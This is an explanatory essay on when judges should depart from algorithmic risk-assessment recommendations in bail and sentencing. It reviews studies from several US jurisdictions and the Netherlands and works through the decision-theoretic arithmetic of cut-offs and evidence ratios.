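The risk assessment's design gave judges little reason to look at it. After years of public criticism, the state's sentencing commission had stopped showing judges the score. If an offender's risk was low or high, the form only advised the judge to seek "Additional Information", usually a background report. But judges already had settled habits about ordering these reports, and nearly half of those interviewed did not find them useful. A report could take 60 days or longer, so ordering one for a low-risk offender might keep him in jail for two more months. Declining to order one for that reason is a sensible departure and doesn't imply that the judge disagrees with the prediction.

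About half of the judges also worried that a formula would not account for the person in front of them, and some trusted their own experience more than the formula. One said voters had "elected" a judge, "not a robot". Pruss argues that distrust of algorithms was a secondary reason, because most of the judges wanted more data at sentencing and several supported other risk tools. Only 17 per cent of the judges she approached agreed to take part, but the commission's figures also showed no change in how often judges ordered reports.

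### Data that could separate the grounds

Neither a departure rate nor a note reading "flight risk" shows which of the three grounds a judge acted on. Defendants' scores give some indication. If a judge releases nearly everyone with 23 points or more and sets bail for nearly everyone below that, she has probably chosen a stricter cut-off than the officials did. If she treats people with the same score very differently, she is responding to something else, which could be private information about their risk or another aim.

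The clearest cases are those where a fact moves the assessed risk in one direction and the judge's decision in the other, as youth does in Virginia. Researchers can also give judges invented cases that differ only in the defendant's age or charge. This prevents information known only to the judge from affecting the results, though judges face no consequences if they decide an invented case badly.

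A more direct method would be to have judges write down their own risk estimates before they decide. In the example with a 30 per cent cut-off, a judge who writes 40 per cent disagrees with the tool about the risk. If she writes 20 per cent and still sets bail, she has a lower tolerance for risk or another aim, and her other cases would help to show which. A judge with a low tolerance can be expected to set bail for almost everyone she puts at 20 per cent, while one who wants to punish will set it mainly when the charge is serious. Judges would need to estimate missed court dates and violence separately, because a judge can reasonably tolerate a 20 per cent chance of a missed hearing but not of a shooting.

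A judge might adjust her risk estimates to fit a decision she had already made, especially if she expected an appeal court to read them. Researchers could partly check for this by following the defendants she released. If she estimated a 40 per cent risk for a group of them and only 20 per cent missed court or were arrested again, her estimates were too high, but researchers could not tell from this whether she had believed them.

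## Whether departures make decisions more accurate

A court can check a judge's risk estimates only for the defendants she released. If she jails a man whom the tool rated low risk, nobody learns whether he would have missed court.

### The outcomes nobody sees

Statisticians call this the selective labels problem, because the judge's own decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe. To get around it, Stevenson and Doleac assumed in their simulation for Virginia that jailed people would have behaved like released people with the same score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that this kind of assumption ignores private information. Suppose ten men have the same score, and a judge jails three of them because they told relatives that they would leave the state. The seven she released are then a poor guide to how the other three would have behaved. They would be a good guide if she had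 jailed the three because they annoyed her, but the court file may look the same in both cases.

Researchers can use court rotas to better estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. In some American cities, the judge on duty hears the bail case, so judges who work similar shifts see a similar mix of defendants. Researchers call this quasi-random assignment because it works much like drawing lots. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants, and 7 of them miss court or pick up a new charge. A lenient colleague releases 90 of every 100, and 13 of them do. If the lenient judge releases everyone the strict judge would release, plus 20 people the strict judge would jail, then those 20 account for the 6 extra cases of misconduct, a rate of 30 per cent.

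A study of departures needs to measure how judges disagree about who is dangerous. This calculation fails if the two judges disagree about that, because the lenient judge may then jail some people whom the strict one would release.

### Comparing a judge with the tool at the same release rate

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, developed a method that allows for such disagreement. They applied it to 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic American city between October 2016 and March 2020. The city's tool scored each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone who scored 6 on the risk of a new arrest, about 16 per cent of cases. Judges departed from 12 per cent of the recommendations to release and 54 per cent of the recommendations to detain,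 or 18 per cent overall. The law there let judges consider only the risk of misconduct, so they were not permitted to depart from a recommendation in order to punish.

A judge can usually reduce defendants' misconduct by releasing fewer of them, so the misconduct rate alone is a poor measure of her skill. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with a version of the tool that released the same share of defendants as she did. If a judge ranks defendants in the same order as the tool and only applies a stricter cut-off, her misconduct rate should match that version's. She can do better or worse only if she chooses different defendants to release.

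Suppose a judge hears 1,000 cases and releases 800 people, and 128 of them commit misconduct, a rate of 16 per cent. The comparison has four steps:

1. Rank all 1,000 defendants by score, and move the tool's cut-off until it would also release 800.
2. Estimate how many of those 800 would commit misconduct if they all went free. The judge jailed some of them, so her own files cannot supply the answer. Instead, look at how all the judges treated defendants with scores this low. If judges who released 80 per cent of them had a misconduct rate of 13 per cent, and judges who released 90 per cent had a rate of 13.5 per cent, extending the line to 100 per cent gives 14 per cent.
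3. Subtract the tool's 14 per cent from the judge's 16 per cent. Her disagreements with the tool add 2 percentage points, or 16 cases of misconduct among the 800 people she released.
4. Repeat this for every judge, and allow for luck in small caseloads before counting how many do better or worse than the tool.

The second step required little extrapolation, because many judges in the city released a large share of defendants, and at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everybody.

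### Results for the 62 judges

At the same release rates, misconduct among released defendants was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent, higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool's. Angelova and colleagues estimate that 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the tool and 10 per cent did better, with a standard error of about 6 percentage points on each share.

They also compared the judges with random release. If a court chose at random whom to release, its misconduct rate would be the average for all defendants, which they put at 14.7 per cent, however many people it released. An estimated 69 per cent of judges did worse than that. The standard error is 14 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be little more than 40 per cent, which would still be large.

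The judges released 83 per cent of defendants, and 15.9 per cent of those released committed misconduct. Angelova and colleagues note that releasing everyone would have lowered this rate. However, the number of misconduct cases per 100 defendants would have risen from about 13 to between 14 and 15, with 17 more people at liberty.

These figures also imply that the 17 people in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 per cent, well below that of the people the judges released. The 9 per cent is imprecise, because the 14.7 per cent figure has a standard error of one percentage point, and an error of that size would move the 9 per cent by about six points.

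The main finding held up in several checks. The share of judges who did worse than the tool was 91 per cent when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. It was at least 87 per cent when they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best or worst about everyone else. It rose to 95 per cent when they compared the judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model. The abstract of the version that Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) later published in the *Review of Economic Studies* gives the same shares of 90 and 10 per cent.

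A judge whose departures do harm overall may still have made some good ones, but they can't be identified from the average. The study also does not measure whether the tool helped, because all 62 judges saw the scores. They might have done even worse without them.

### How the better judges used private information

To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues divided the judges by how likely each was to be doing worse than the tool. The better group's misconduct rate averaged 1.5 percentage points below the tool's, and the other group's averaged 3.5 points above it.

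Judges who improved on the tool departed from its recommendations about as often as judges who did worse than it, for people with similar scores and records. A numerical cap on departures would therefore have restricted both groups equally. Experience, sex, race, political party, a law degree and past work as a prosecutor did not predict which group a judge was in. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the group that improved on the tool.

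The better and weaker judges differed in how well they used information outside the recorded facts. The researchers trained a model to imitate each group's decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges' defendants had lower misconduct rates than the model's decisions would have produced, so whatever else these judges considered was useful. The weaker judges' defendants had higher rates than their model would have produced, so these judges would have done better by deciding as they usually did on the recorded facts and ignoring everything else about the defendant.

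The weaker judges were more reluctant than the better judges to release people with no telephone number or with an address in another state, though neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more willing to release people accused of violence against an adult and people a pretrial officer had recorded a warning about, even though both facts predicted misconduct.

They also set money bail about 10 percentage points more often for defendants with the same score. The report they were given contained nothing about a defendant's finances, so a moderate-looking amount could jail a low-risk defendant with no savings and free a high-risk one whose family could pay. The better judges made more use of supervision, drug and alcohol conditions, and orders to stay away from a victim. This weakens the evidence that they were better at predicting, because if supervision works, a judge who orders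 more of it will have a lower misconduct rate even if she is no better than her colleagues at judging who is dangerous.

Esthappan cites a finding that judges departed more strictly after an unrelated defendant was arrested for a violent crime. The change came mainly from the weaker judges, whose release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rate hardly changed. The tool had rated most of the additional detainees low risk, and misconduct did not measurably decline. Across all judges, release rates fell by 10 percentage points for non-white defendants and by less than one point for white defendants.

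Among the 28 judges who answered a survey, those in the better group were more likely to give weight to mental health, drug use and financial resources, and less likely to give weight to personal characteristics such as race. The survey result is only suggestive because so few judges answered, but it is consistent with the court records.

Public pressure can change how closely judges follow a tool without making their decisions more accurate. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges seeking re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. The judges returned to their usual practice soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct rates changed little. This supports Albright's suggestion that judges use recommendations to protect themselves from blame.

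From these results, a court could be fairly sure that a few of its judges improve on the tool, but it would have trouble identifying them. Judges' performance in the first half of their cases predicted their performance in the second half, with a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for chance, so the differences between judges are not just luck. But Angelova and colleagues warn that most of their estimates for individual judges are too imprecise to rely on.

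### Simulations from New York

The best-known earlier comparison is *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, a 2018 study of bail in New York City by Kleinberg and colleagues. They trained a machine-learning model on the records of released defendants and simulated the results of letting it make the decisions. Like Angelova and colleagues, they relied on quasi-random assignment and on a law that let judges consider only a narrow set of risks. They tried a range of assumptions about how people jailed by even the most lenient judges would have behaved if released.

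According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, following the model could have cut crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. "Crime" here mainly meant missing court. The simulated decisions also reduced racial disparities.

The judges had particular trouble with the riskiest defendants. They released people with a predicted risk of 75 per cent almost as often as people with a predicted risk of 48 per cent. Stricter judges drew their extra detentions from every level of risk rather than concentrating them on the most dangerous people. Many errors were related to the current charge. Judges tended to release high-risk people facing minor charges and to treat low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. Goh and colleagues found a similar emphasis on the charge in New York cases from 2021 to 2023.

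A model trained to copy the judges' decisions also outperformed the judges. It reproduced their general habits, good and bad, but not the variation caused by fatigue or dislike of a particular defendant. At least part of the judges' error therefore came from inconsistency, which a judge could reduce without knowing anything more about her defendants.

Kleinberg and colleagues had to assume a good deal about what judges want. Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same data under weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20 per cent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Results improved when a model's decisions replaced the judges' in the kinds of case where they made such mistakes. Whether replacing all their decisions was also wise depended on how one weighed jail against misconduct. Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions* points out that the study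 looked only at whether people came back to court.

The 20 per cent from New York and the 90 per cent from the mid-Atlantic city can both be right. Rambachan's figure is a minimum and covers only judges whose errors follow a pattern. Angelova and colleagues counted every judge who did worse than the tool, including those whose errors were random.

### The Dane County trial

The first field trial to test how real judges use the algorithm's advice, which a simulation cannot do, took place in Dane County, Wisconsin. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial. At a bail hearing, the judge chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court that requires no deposit. In a randomly selected half of the cases, the judge received the PSA scores and a recommendation. In the other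 half, the judge received neither, but the researchers knew what the PSA would have recommended.

Random selection solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose 70 of every 100 defendants would behave well if released. Nobody knows this number, but random selection should make it about the same with and without the PSA. If judges without the PSA release 55 of these 70, they set bail unnecessarily for the other 15. If judges with the PSA release 57, they set it unnecessarily for 13, so the PSA prevents 2 unnecessary bail orders in every 100 cases. If the true number were 75, the two groups would have 20 and 18 unnecessary orders, and the difference would still be 2.

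Judges who saw the PSA made errors at about the same rate as those who did not, and the difference was not significant. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an analysis of preliminary data from the trial, also found little overall effect, but it found hints that the PSA made decisions more lenient for women and stricter for men whom it rated as risky.

Judges agreed with the PSA's advice in 69.9 per cent of cases when they had not seen the PSA and in 75.5 per cent when they had, so deference probably explains little of the agreement. If seeing the PSA only ever moved judges towards its advice, it changed five or six decisions in every 100 and could not have corrected more errors than that.

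The trial showed no significant improvement, but it could easily have missed an improvement of two or three percentage points, which is about the average gap between the judges and the tool in the mid-Atlantic city. For an outcome that affects about 30 per cent of defendants, the difference between two groups of this size has a standard error of about 2 points.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how well the PSA's recommendations would have done without a judge. This is harder to answer because no group of defendants in the trial received whatever the PSA advised. When the judge set bail and the PSA advised release, nobody knows how the defendant would have behaved if released. The researchers therefore calculated the best and worst results that their data allowed. The PSA alone did significantly worse than the judges on missed court dates and new violent arrests, mostly because it recommended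 bail for too many people who would have behaved well without bail.

They tested a large language model in the same way, and it also did worse than the judges. Their manuscript dates from October 2024, and language models have improved so much since then that the result is weak evidence about current ones. They also tested the model as a replacement for the judge, not as an adviser. A language model can explain its advice and respond to objections, so the cases in which judges follow it might be quite different from those in which they follow a PSA score. The explanations could help judges spot a weak recommendation, or could make it sound better than it is.

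Scores can also have little influence on experts outside the courts. Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026), in *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, studied 19,545 applications to a selective American university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally accurate models, chosen at random, and the models often disagreed about the same applicant. A more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. When experts give a score so little weight, it can do little to improve or worsen their decisions.

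### When to show the advice and when to follow it

A tool that makes no difference on average may still help in some kinds of case and do harm in others. Ben-Michael and colleagues derive rules for when a court should show a judge the recommendation and when the judge should follow it.

Someone first has to decide how bad an unnecessary bail order is compared with a release that ends in misconduct. The researchers can then compare cases with and without the PSA for each group, such as young defendants or people with no record. Suppose that judges who see the PSA release 5 more young defendants in every 100, and that 3 of the 5 behave well while 2 commit misconduct. If the two kinds of error count equally, the PSA has removed 3 errors and added 2, so the court should show it to judges. If an unnecessary bail order counts only half as much as misconduct, the 3 errors removed count as 1.5, which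 is less than the 2 added, so the court should not show it.

Working out when a judge should follow the advice is harder. Suppose that for 40 people of a certain kind, the judge set bail and the PSA advised release. How they would have behaved if released is unknown, but suppose the rest of the trial shows that between 5 and 15 of them would have committed misconduct. Following the PSA would then have spared at least 25 people an unnecessary bail order and led to at most 15 cases of misconduct. If the two errors count equally, the judge should follow the PSA even on the worst assumption. If misconduct is three times as bad as unnecessary bail, the right choice depends on where the true number falls between 5 and 15, which the data do not show.

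These rules are more precise than a general instruction to use the tool with care, and the trial's data can show whether a given rule is likely to work. But courts that weigh the two errors differently will get different rules from the same data. Splitting 1,891 cases by age, charge and record also leaves few cases in each group, so a rule's good results in Dane County might be largely due to chance.

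### Why the studies disagree

The tool tested in the mid-Atlantic city did better than most judges, but the one in Dane County did worse than the judges there. The choice of cut-off may explain much of this difference. Angelova and colleagues moved the tool's cut-off to match each judge's release rate, so they tested only how well it ranked people. Ben-Michael and colleagues tested the PSA's recommendations unchanged, including a cut-off that local officials had chosen. The PSA recommended cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases, and the judges set it in about 25 per cent.

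That difference alone can make a tool look inaccurate. Suppose a judge and a tool rank 100 defendants in exactly the same order, but the judge sets bail for the riskiest 25 and the tool recommends it for the riskiest 36. Of the 11 people they disagree about, 4 would commit misconduct on release and 7 would not. The judge is wrong about 4 of them and the tool about 7, although their rankings are identical. If wrongly releasing someone and wrongly setting bail count equally as errors, setting bail is right only for people who are more likely than not to commit misconduct, and few defendants are. The more lenient of two equally good forecasters will therefore usually make fewer errors. The early analysis of the trial similarly suggested that the PSA's advice may be too severe unless a community considers misconduct serious enough.

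In a trial in four Utah counties, judges were stricter than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which covered 9,855 first arrests and again showed judges the PSA in a random selection of cases.

| Judge's decision compared with the PSA's advice | Dane County, PSA not shown | Dane County, PSA shown | Utah, PSA not shown | Utah, PSA shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
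| Same | 69.9% | 75.5% | 42.3% | 48.3% |
| Stricter | 9.4% | 7.4% | 52.7% | 46.1% |
| More lenient | 20.7% | 17.1% | 5.0% | 5.6% |

In both places, showing judges the PSA raised agreement by about 6 points. In Dane County, the overall use of cash bail barely changed because judges became stricter in some cases and more lenient in others. In Utah, release without bail rose from about 18 to 24 per cent of cases. The same tool can therefore have quite different effects, depending on where local officials set the cut-off and how strict judges already were.

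The judges also had different amounts of private information. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely involved a prosecutor. In Dane County, they decided at a hearing. If departures are useful because judges have information that the tool lacks, judges who hear more should make better departures. The studies don't test this directly, but research by De-Arteaga and colleagues, which Lee and colleagues cite, gives it some support. Staff who screened calls to a child welfare hotline were less likely to follow a tool when the score on their screen was wrong, even though departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

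The two studies also addressed different questions. In Dane County, the researchers compared judges who had the tool with judges who did not, whereas in the mid-Atlantic city every judge had it. A tool can improve people's judgement even if they still do worse than the tool alone. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a laboratory experiment by Green and Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's advice made better predictions than those who did not, but worse predictions than the algorithm alone.

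Finally, the tools differed. The mid-Atlantic city had developed its tool using data on its own defendants and updated it several times, whereas the PSA uses the same scoring rules everywhere. A judge should find it easier to improve on a tool that fits her county poorly.

### Whether bail would have changed anything

All these comparisons treat bail or detention as correct if the defendant would have committed misconduct on release. Imai and colleagues object that this ignores what happens when the judge does set bail. They divide defendants into four types. "Safe" people would not face a new charge whether or not the judge set bail, and "hopeless" people would face one in both cases. "Preventable" people would face one only if released without bail. "Backlash" people would face one only if the judge set bail, perhaps because they lost a job during a week in jail.

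Suppose 100 defendants have the same risk score. Of these, 62 would pick up no new charges whether or not the judge set bail, 20 would pick up new charges either way, 10 would do so only if released without bail, and 8 only if bail were set. If the judge releases them all without bail, 30 pick up new charges. If she sets bail for them all, 28 do. She can learn about the 30 from the risk score, but not that bail for everyone would reduce that number by only 2. The 30 alone may therefore look like a good reason for bail.

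The raw figures from Utah show how easily this can mislead. Judges who had not seen the PSA set bail for most of the people it would have recommended for release. Within this group, 14.0 per cent of those for whom bail was set had a new charge or citation within two years, compared with 9.8 per cent of those the judges released. The judges may have spotted the riskier people. But bail may also have led some people to offend who otherwise would not have, and the figures would then make it look as though the judges had predicted offences that their own decisions had caused.

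## What would justify a departure in a single case

Averages over thousands of cases do little to help a judge decide whether her reason for rejecting the algorithm's recommendation for one defendant is strong enough. She can answer that question partly with arithmetic.

### Where the cut-off comes from

A judge who chooses between release and jail can make two errors. She can jail someone who would have behaved, at a cost *C*, or release someone who then commits misconduct, at a cost *L*. Let *p* be the probability of misconduct on release. The expected cost of jail is (1 − *p*) × *C*, because jail is an error only if he would have behaved. The expected cost of release is *p* × *L*. Jail is therefore the better choice when

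*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If misconduct on release and needless jail are equally bad, the cut-off is 50 per cent. If misconduct is one and a half times as bad, the cut-off is 1 / 2.5, or 40 per cent. If it is nineteen times as bad, the cut-off is 5 per cent. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of cut-off normative rather than empirical, and ask whether it should be lower for violent crimes. Under this formula it should, if violence does more harm than other misconduct. A judge may then need two cut-offs for the same defendant, with a lower one for the risk of a shooting than for the risk of a missed hearing.

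The formula favours jail in one respect, because it counts no harm from jailing a man who would have committed misconduct, although he also loses his liberty and perhaps his home. If jail does the same harm, *C*, to every defendant, the judge should compare *C* with *p* × *L*. The cut-off then rises to *C* / *L*, which is 67 per cent instead of 40 if misconduct is still one and a half times as bad as jail. The examples below use the simpler formula and a cut-off of 40 per cent.

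### How strong a new fact must be

Suppose the tool puts a man's risk of misconduct at 20 per cent, so it recommends release. The judge then learns that he told a cousin he would leave the state before trial. Of 1,000 defendants with his score, 200 would commit misconduct and 800 would not. If 30 per cent of the 200 (60 people) and 5 per cent of the 800 (40 people) have announced a plan like his, then 60 of the 100 people who announced one would commit misconduct. His risk is now 60 per cent, and the judge should jail him.

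The result depends on how much more common the fact is among people who would commit misconduct than among those who would not. Here it is six times as common (30 per cent against 5). Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, puts this in terms of odds, the chance of misconduct divided by the chance of good behaviour:

*new odds* = *old odds* × *ratio*

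A risk of 20 per cent means odds of 0.25. Multiplying by 6 gives odds of 1.5, or a risk of 60 per cent. The 40 per cent cut-off means odds of about 0.67, so the smallest ratio that would justify jail is 0.67 / 0.25, or about 2.7.

The table repeats the calculation for other scores. Its last column shows how much worse jail is than release if the new fact turns out to be worthless, with *C* set at 10 and *L* at 15.

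| Tool's estimate of risk | Ratio needed to justify jail | Extra expected cost of jail if the fact is worthless |
|---|---|---|
| 35% | 1.2 | 1.25 |
| 20% | 2.7 | 5 |
| 5% | 12.7 | 8.75 |

Near the cut-off, weak evidence is enough to justify a departure, and a mistake does little harm. At a score of 5 per cent, the judge needs evidence about ten times as strong as near the cut-off, and a mistake does seven times as much harm. Lenient departures likewise need stronger evidence further from the cut-off. If the tool puts the risk at 60 per cent, a fact in the defendant's favour must be 2.25 times as common among people who would behave as among those who would not.

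A uniform limit on departures does not reflect this difference. Suppose a rule let judges depart only for facts with a ratio of at least 3. It would forbid many good departures at a score of 35 per cent and permit bad ones at 5 per cent, where a ratio of 3 raises the risk only to about 14 per cent. A better rule would require stronger reasons the further the score is from the cut-off. Neither New Jersey's standard of review nor Florida's does this. The principle in *Gall*, that a major departure needs a more significant justification, is similar, but it concerns the distance between two sentences rather than between a score and a cut-off.

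### What the judge does not know

Judges almost never know these ratios. To work one out, a judge would have to know how often the fact occurs among people who behave well, and she has little reason to think about them. She may remember several defendants with no telephone who vanished, and forget the many others who came to court. The weaker judges in the study by Angelova and colleagues made roughly this mistake. A judge also never learns how the people she jailed would have behaved if released.

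The judge may be unsure whether the fact is true. If she thinks the cousin is as likely to be lying as telling the truth, the man's risk is about 38 per cent, midway between 60 per cent and the 16 per cent for people with his score who announced no plan. That is just below the cut-off. Facts can also overlap. If a man lost his flat because he had lost his job, she should not multiply by a separate ratio for each loss.

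Even the starting point may be unclear, because many courts receive a label instead of a probability. The Dutch probation service uses the tool OxRec for offending in general and STATIC-99R for men accused or convicted of sexual offences. According to *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*, a February 2026 report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), "high" risk starts at 50 per cent for general reoffending on OxRec and at 19.6 per cent on STATIC-99R. With a cut-off of 40 per cent, two men both labelled "high" could therefore fall on opposite sides. Staff could easily miss the difference, because the software shows them no percentage for STATIC-99R.

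### Facts that overwhelm the formula

Sometimes a judge does not need to know the ratio. In a 1954 book comparing formulas with expert judgement, the psychologist Paul Meehl imagined an equation that gives a professor a 90 per cent chance of going to the cinema tonight. If we learn that the professor has just broken a leg, which the equation does not take into account, we should drop the equation even though nobody has collected data on injured professors.

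The broken leg is a good reason because it is easy to verify, obviously affects the outcome, and is too rare for the formula to include. A courtroom equivalent would be a defendant who has a high score for violence but has been paralysed by a stroke. In the other direction, police might find that a low-scoring defendant has sold his house and bought a one-way ticket for the day before his trial. The ratio in either case is so large that the judge could misjudge it by a factor of five and still be right to depart.

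Most private information is much weaker than this. The tool did not count the juvenile record in *State v. C.W.*, which was serious but did not settle how the defendant would behave. Meehl was also wary of exceptions. In all of the twenty or so comparisons that existed when he wrote, the statistical method had done at least as well as the experts, even though they were free to look for broken legs, evidently because people find too many of them.

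Some judges object to scores because every defendant is different. The psychologist Gordon Allport argued similarly in 1942 that if 80 per cent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, because his own life determines what he will do. Allport may be right, but a judge has to decide without seeing the defendant's whole life. Uniqueness also cannot change the odds, because it is equally common among people who will offend and people who will not, which makes its ratio exactly 1. To justify a departure, a judge needs to name a specific difference that does change the odds.

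### What magistrates knew in Harris County

In *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026), Manchanda, Chen and colleagues looked for the facts that judges use but that are missing from court data. They studied 22,361 bail decisions by 21 magistrates in Harris County, Texas, between 2020 and 2025. The cases were the more serious misdemeanours, such as domestic violence and repeated drunk driving. In these cases, the magistrate hears a prosecutor and a public defender, then either grants a personal bond, which requires no payment, or sets money bail. Magistrates granted a personal bond in 17.5 per cent of cases.

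For each magistrate, the researchers searched for simple decision trees that reproduced her past decisions. A decision tree is a short series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the defendant is under 25 and whether he has a case pending. Several trees can fit one magistrate about equally well, so the researchers kept every tree that came within 1 per cent of the best. They called a decision "unexplainable" if all of her trees failed to reproduce it.

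These decisions made up between 2 and 33 per cent of each magistrate's cases, and about 18 per cent overall. The researchers read the hearing records for 100 of them and traced every one to one of three causes:

- The form was wrong. In one case somebody had ticked the boxes for both a personal bond and money bail.
- The magistrate knew about events in another county. One defendant said he had missed court because he was in custody elsewhere, and she granted a personal bond.
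- The magistrate knew details that the data did not record. Two men faced the same class of family assault charge. One had slammed a car door on a woman's ankle, and he got a personal bond. The other had repeatedly punched his wife and hit their three-month-old child, and he did not.

The researchers in this study compared each magistrate's decisions with rules fitted to her own earlier decisions. No magistrate was overriding a risk tool. Pretrial staff did send recommendations, but the researchers did not examine how often magistrates rejected them. The 18 per cent is therefore neither a departure rate nor an estimate of how many departures would be justified.

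The study usefully shows what private information looks like. Much of it is ordinary, and better records could supply some of it to a tool. But a reason found in the file may not have caused the decision, since records of hearings that the trees predicted correctly would probably contain vivid details too.

The magistrates also differed in ways that private information is unlikely to explain. When the researchers matched similar cases, the same magistrate reached the same result about 76 per cent of the time, while two different magistrates agreed only about 55 per cent of the time. For one pair, the trees predicted opposite decisions for 94 per cent of defendants aged 24 or younger. Both magistrates could see each defendant's age, so they must have disagreed about what it meant.

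### Wrong inputs

A man who missed a court date because he was in custody elsewhere has a strong argument against a score that counts the absence. His word alone is weak evidence, because someone who had stayed at home might tell the same story. A jail log is much stronger evidence, and a court officer can get one with a phone call.

If the log confirms his account, the judge can have the score recalculated rather than guess how much to adjust. Suppose the same thing had happened to the invented defendant. Without last year's missed date, his total for missing court falls from four points to two, and his total for a new arrest falls from five to four. The judge should then start from the recommendation for the corrected scores.

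Responsibility for such errors can extend beyond individual clerks. *Hundreds of criminal convictions undermined by admin errors* (DutchNews.nl, 2025) reports that the Dutch court of audit criticised successive justice ministers for leaving civil servants without clear guidance on how to handle errors in criminal records. Some of the errors may require new court rulings. A tool that uses such records will carry their mistakes into its scores, even if its arithmetic is correct.

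### Faults in the tool itself

OxRec shows that the arithmetic can be wrong too. NL Times' *Probation algorithm may be discriminatory, often underestimates chance of reoffending* (2026) reports that the Dutch probation service used it about 44,000 times a year to advise judges and prosecutors. Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found three faults that had been in the software since the service adopted it in 2018:

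- Programmers had swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. This made the estimates too low for prisoners and too high for everyone else.
- The software classed people who had spent less than six months in custody as not detained. Because of the swap, they got the right formula by accident.
- The weight for drug problems in the formula for general reoffending was 0.512 instead of 0.571.

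The inspectorate also objected to how the service had adapted the tool. Its developers had built it from data on Swedish prisoners between 2001 and 2009, but the Dutch service applied it to suspects and to people who had never been in prison. Eleven of the thirteen variables had new definitions. In Sweden, "working" meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counted volunteering and looking after children. The tool's AUC was 0.75 in Sweden and 0.68 in a Dutch test. The service lowered everyone's estimates to suit Dutch reoffending rates, but never recalculated the weights.

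To measure the faults' combined effect, the inspectorate ran the tool with and without them on every possible combination of answers. The risk category for general reoffending was wrong in about 21 per cent of combinations, too low in 14.4 per cent and too high in 6.7 per cent. For violent reoffending it was wrong in about 6 per cent. Real defendants are not spread evenly over these combinations, so the share of defendants given a wrong category may have been higher or lower.

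Before anyone discovered the swap, a judge could not have noticed it from a single report. OxRec's formula is public, so a defence lawyer could have recalculated a client's score and found the discrepancy, but the faults went unnoticed for years. Probation staff were not well placed to find them either. The inspectorate says that nobody had taught them to recognise when a result was less reliable, and that an internal podcast compared their judgement without OxRec to tossing a coin.

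Once an official body has reported such a fault, a judge who receives an affected score should have it recalculated or set it aside, whatever she thinks of the defendant. She should not assume that the true risk is higher just because most of the errors were underestimates, since the swap made the estimates for people outside prison too high. The inspectorate told the heads of the probation service about its first findings in July 2025, and the service paused OxRec on 12 February 2026. During those seven months, a judge could have acted on the fault only if somebody had told her about it.

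Nobody knows how many decisions the faults changed. The inspectorate did not investigate what prosecutors and courts did with the advice. An official quoted by DutchNews.nl (2026) could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the tool, but thought it very unlikely.

OxRec also used income and a score for the person's neighbourhood. The inspectorate concluded that these could lead to discrimination against people with a migration background, and that the service had not taken the precautions the law requires. The official replied that there had been enough scientific evidence to treat both as relevant. This does not answer the inspectorate's objection, because the law can forbid a court to use a fact even if it predicts reoffending well.

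### People the tool does not fit

A tool may work badly for a particular defendant even though every input is correct and the software is sound. OxRec's Dutch users could not record a serious mental illness, and the software treated everybody as if they had none. Its developers had found that such illnesses were associated with a higher risk. A judge who has a psychiatrist's report of a defendant's psychosis therefore knows that the defendant's score is probably too low.

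Usually it is less clear in which direction the judge should depart from the score. Suppose a tool built on data from men who had been in prison gives a 60 per cent risk for a woman who has never been arrested before. The judge can reasonably doubt that figure without knowing the right one. Without other evidence, she should move her estimate towards the average for similar local defendants. If that average is 25 per cent, she has a reason to release the woman. If the tool had given 20 per cent, the same doubt would move her estimate up towards 25 per cent, which is still below the cut-off. A poor fit between the tool and the defendant can therefore justify rejecting an extreme score, but it cannot justify detaining someone when both the score and the average are below the cut-off.

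As a risk-assessment tool ages, it can become unsuitable for a whole generation. In *Cohort bias in predictive risk assessments of future criminal justice system involvement*, Montana, Nagin and colleagues (2023) found that the relationship between risk factors and later arrest changed from one birth cohort to the next. According to Harvard Gazette's *How social change brings bias to predictive models used in criminal justice*, people born in the 1980s grew up with high crime and the war on drugs, while crime was falling rapidly as those born in the 1990s came of age. Models trained on the older group substantially overpredicted arrests in the younger one.

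Suppose an old tool puts a young man's risk of misconduct at 45 per cent, but only 30 per cent of recent defendants with his score committed misconduct. A judge who knows this should release him. She should do the same for everyone else with that score, because the correction doesn't depend on anything particular to him. If she makes the correction and another judge does not, defendants with the same risk will get different results, so officials need to update the tool.

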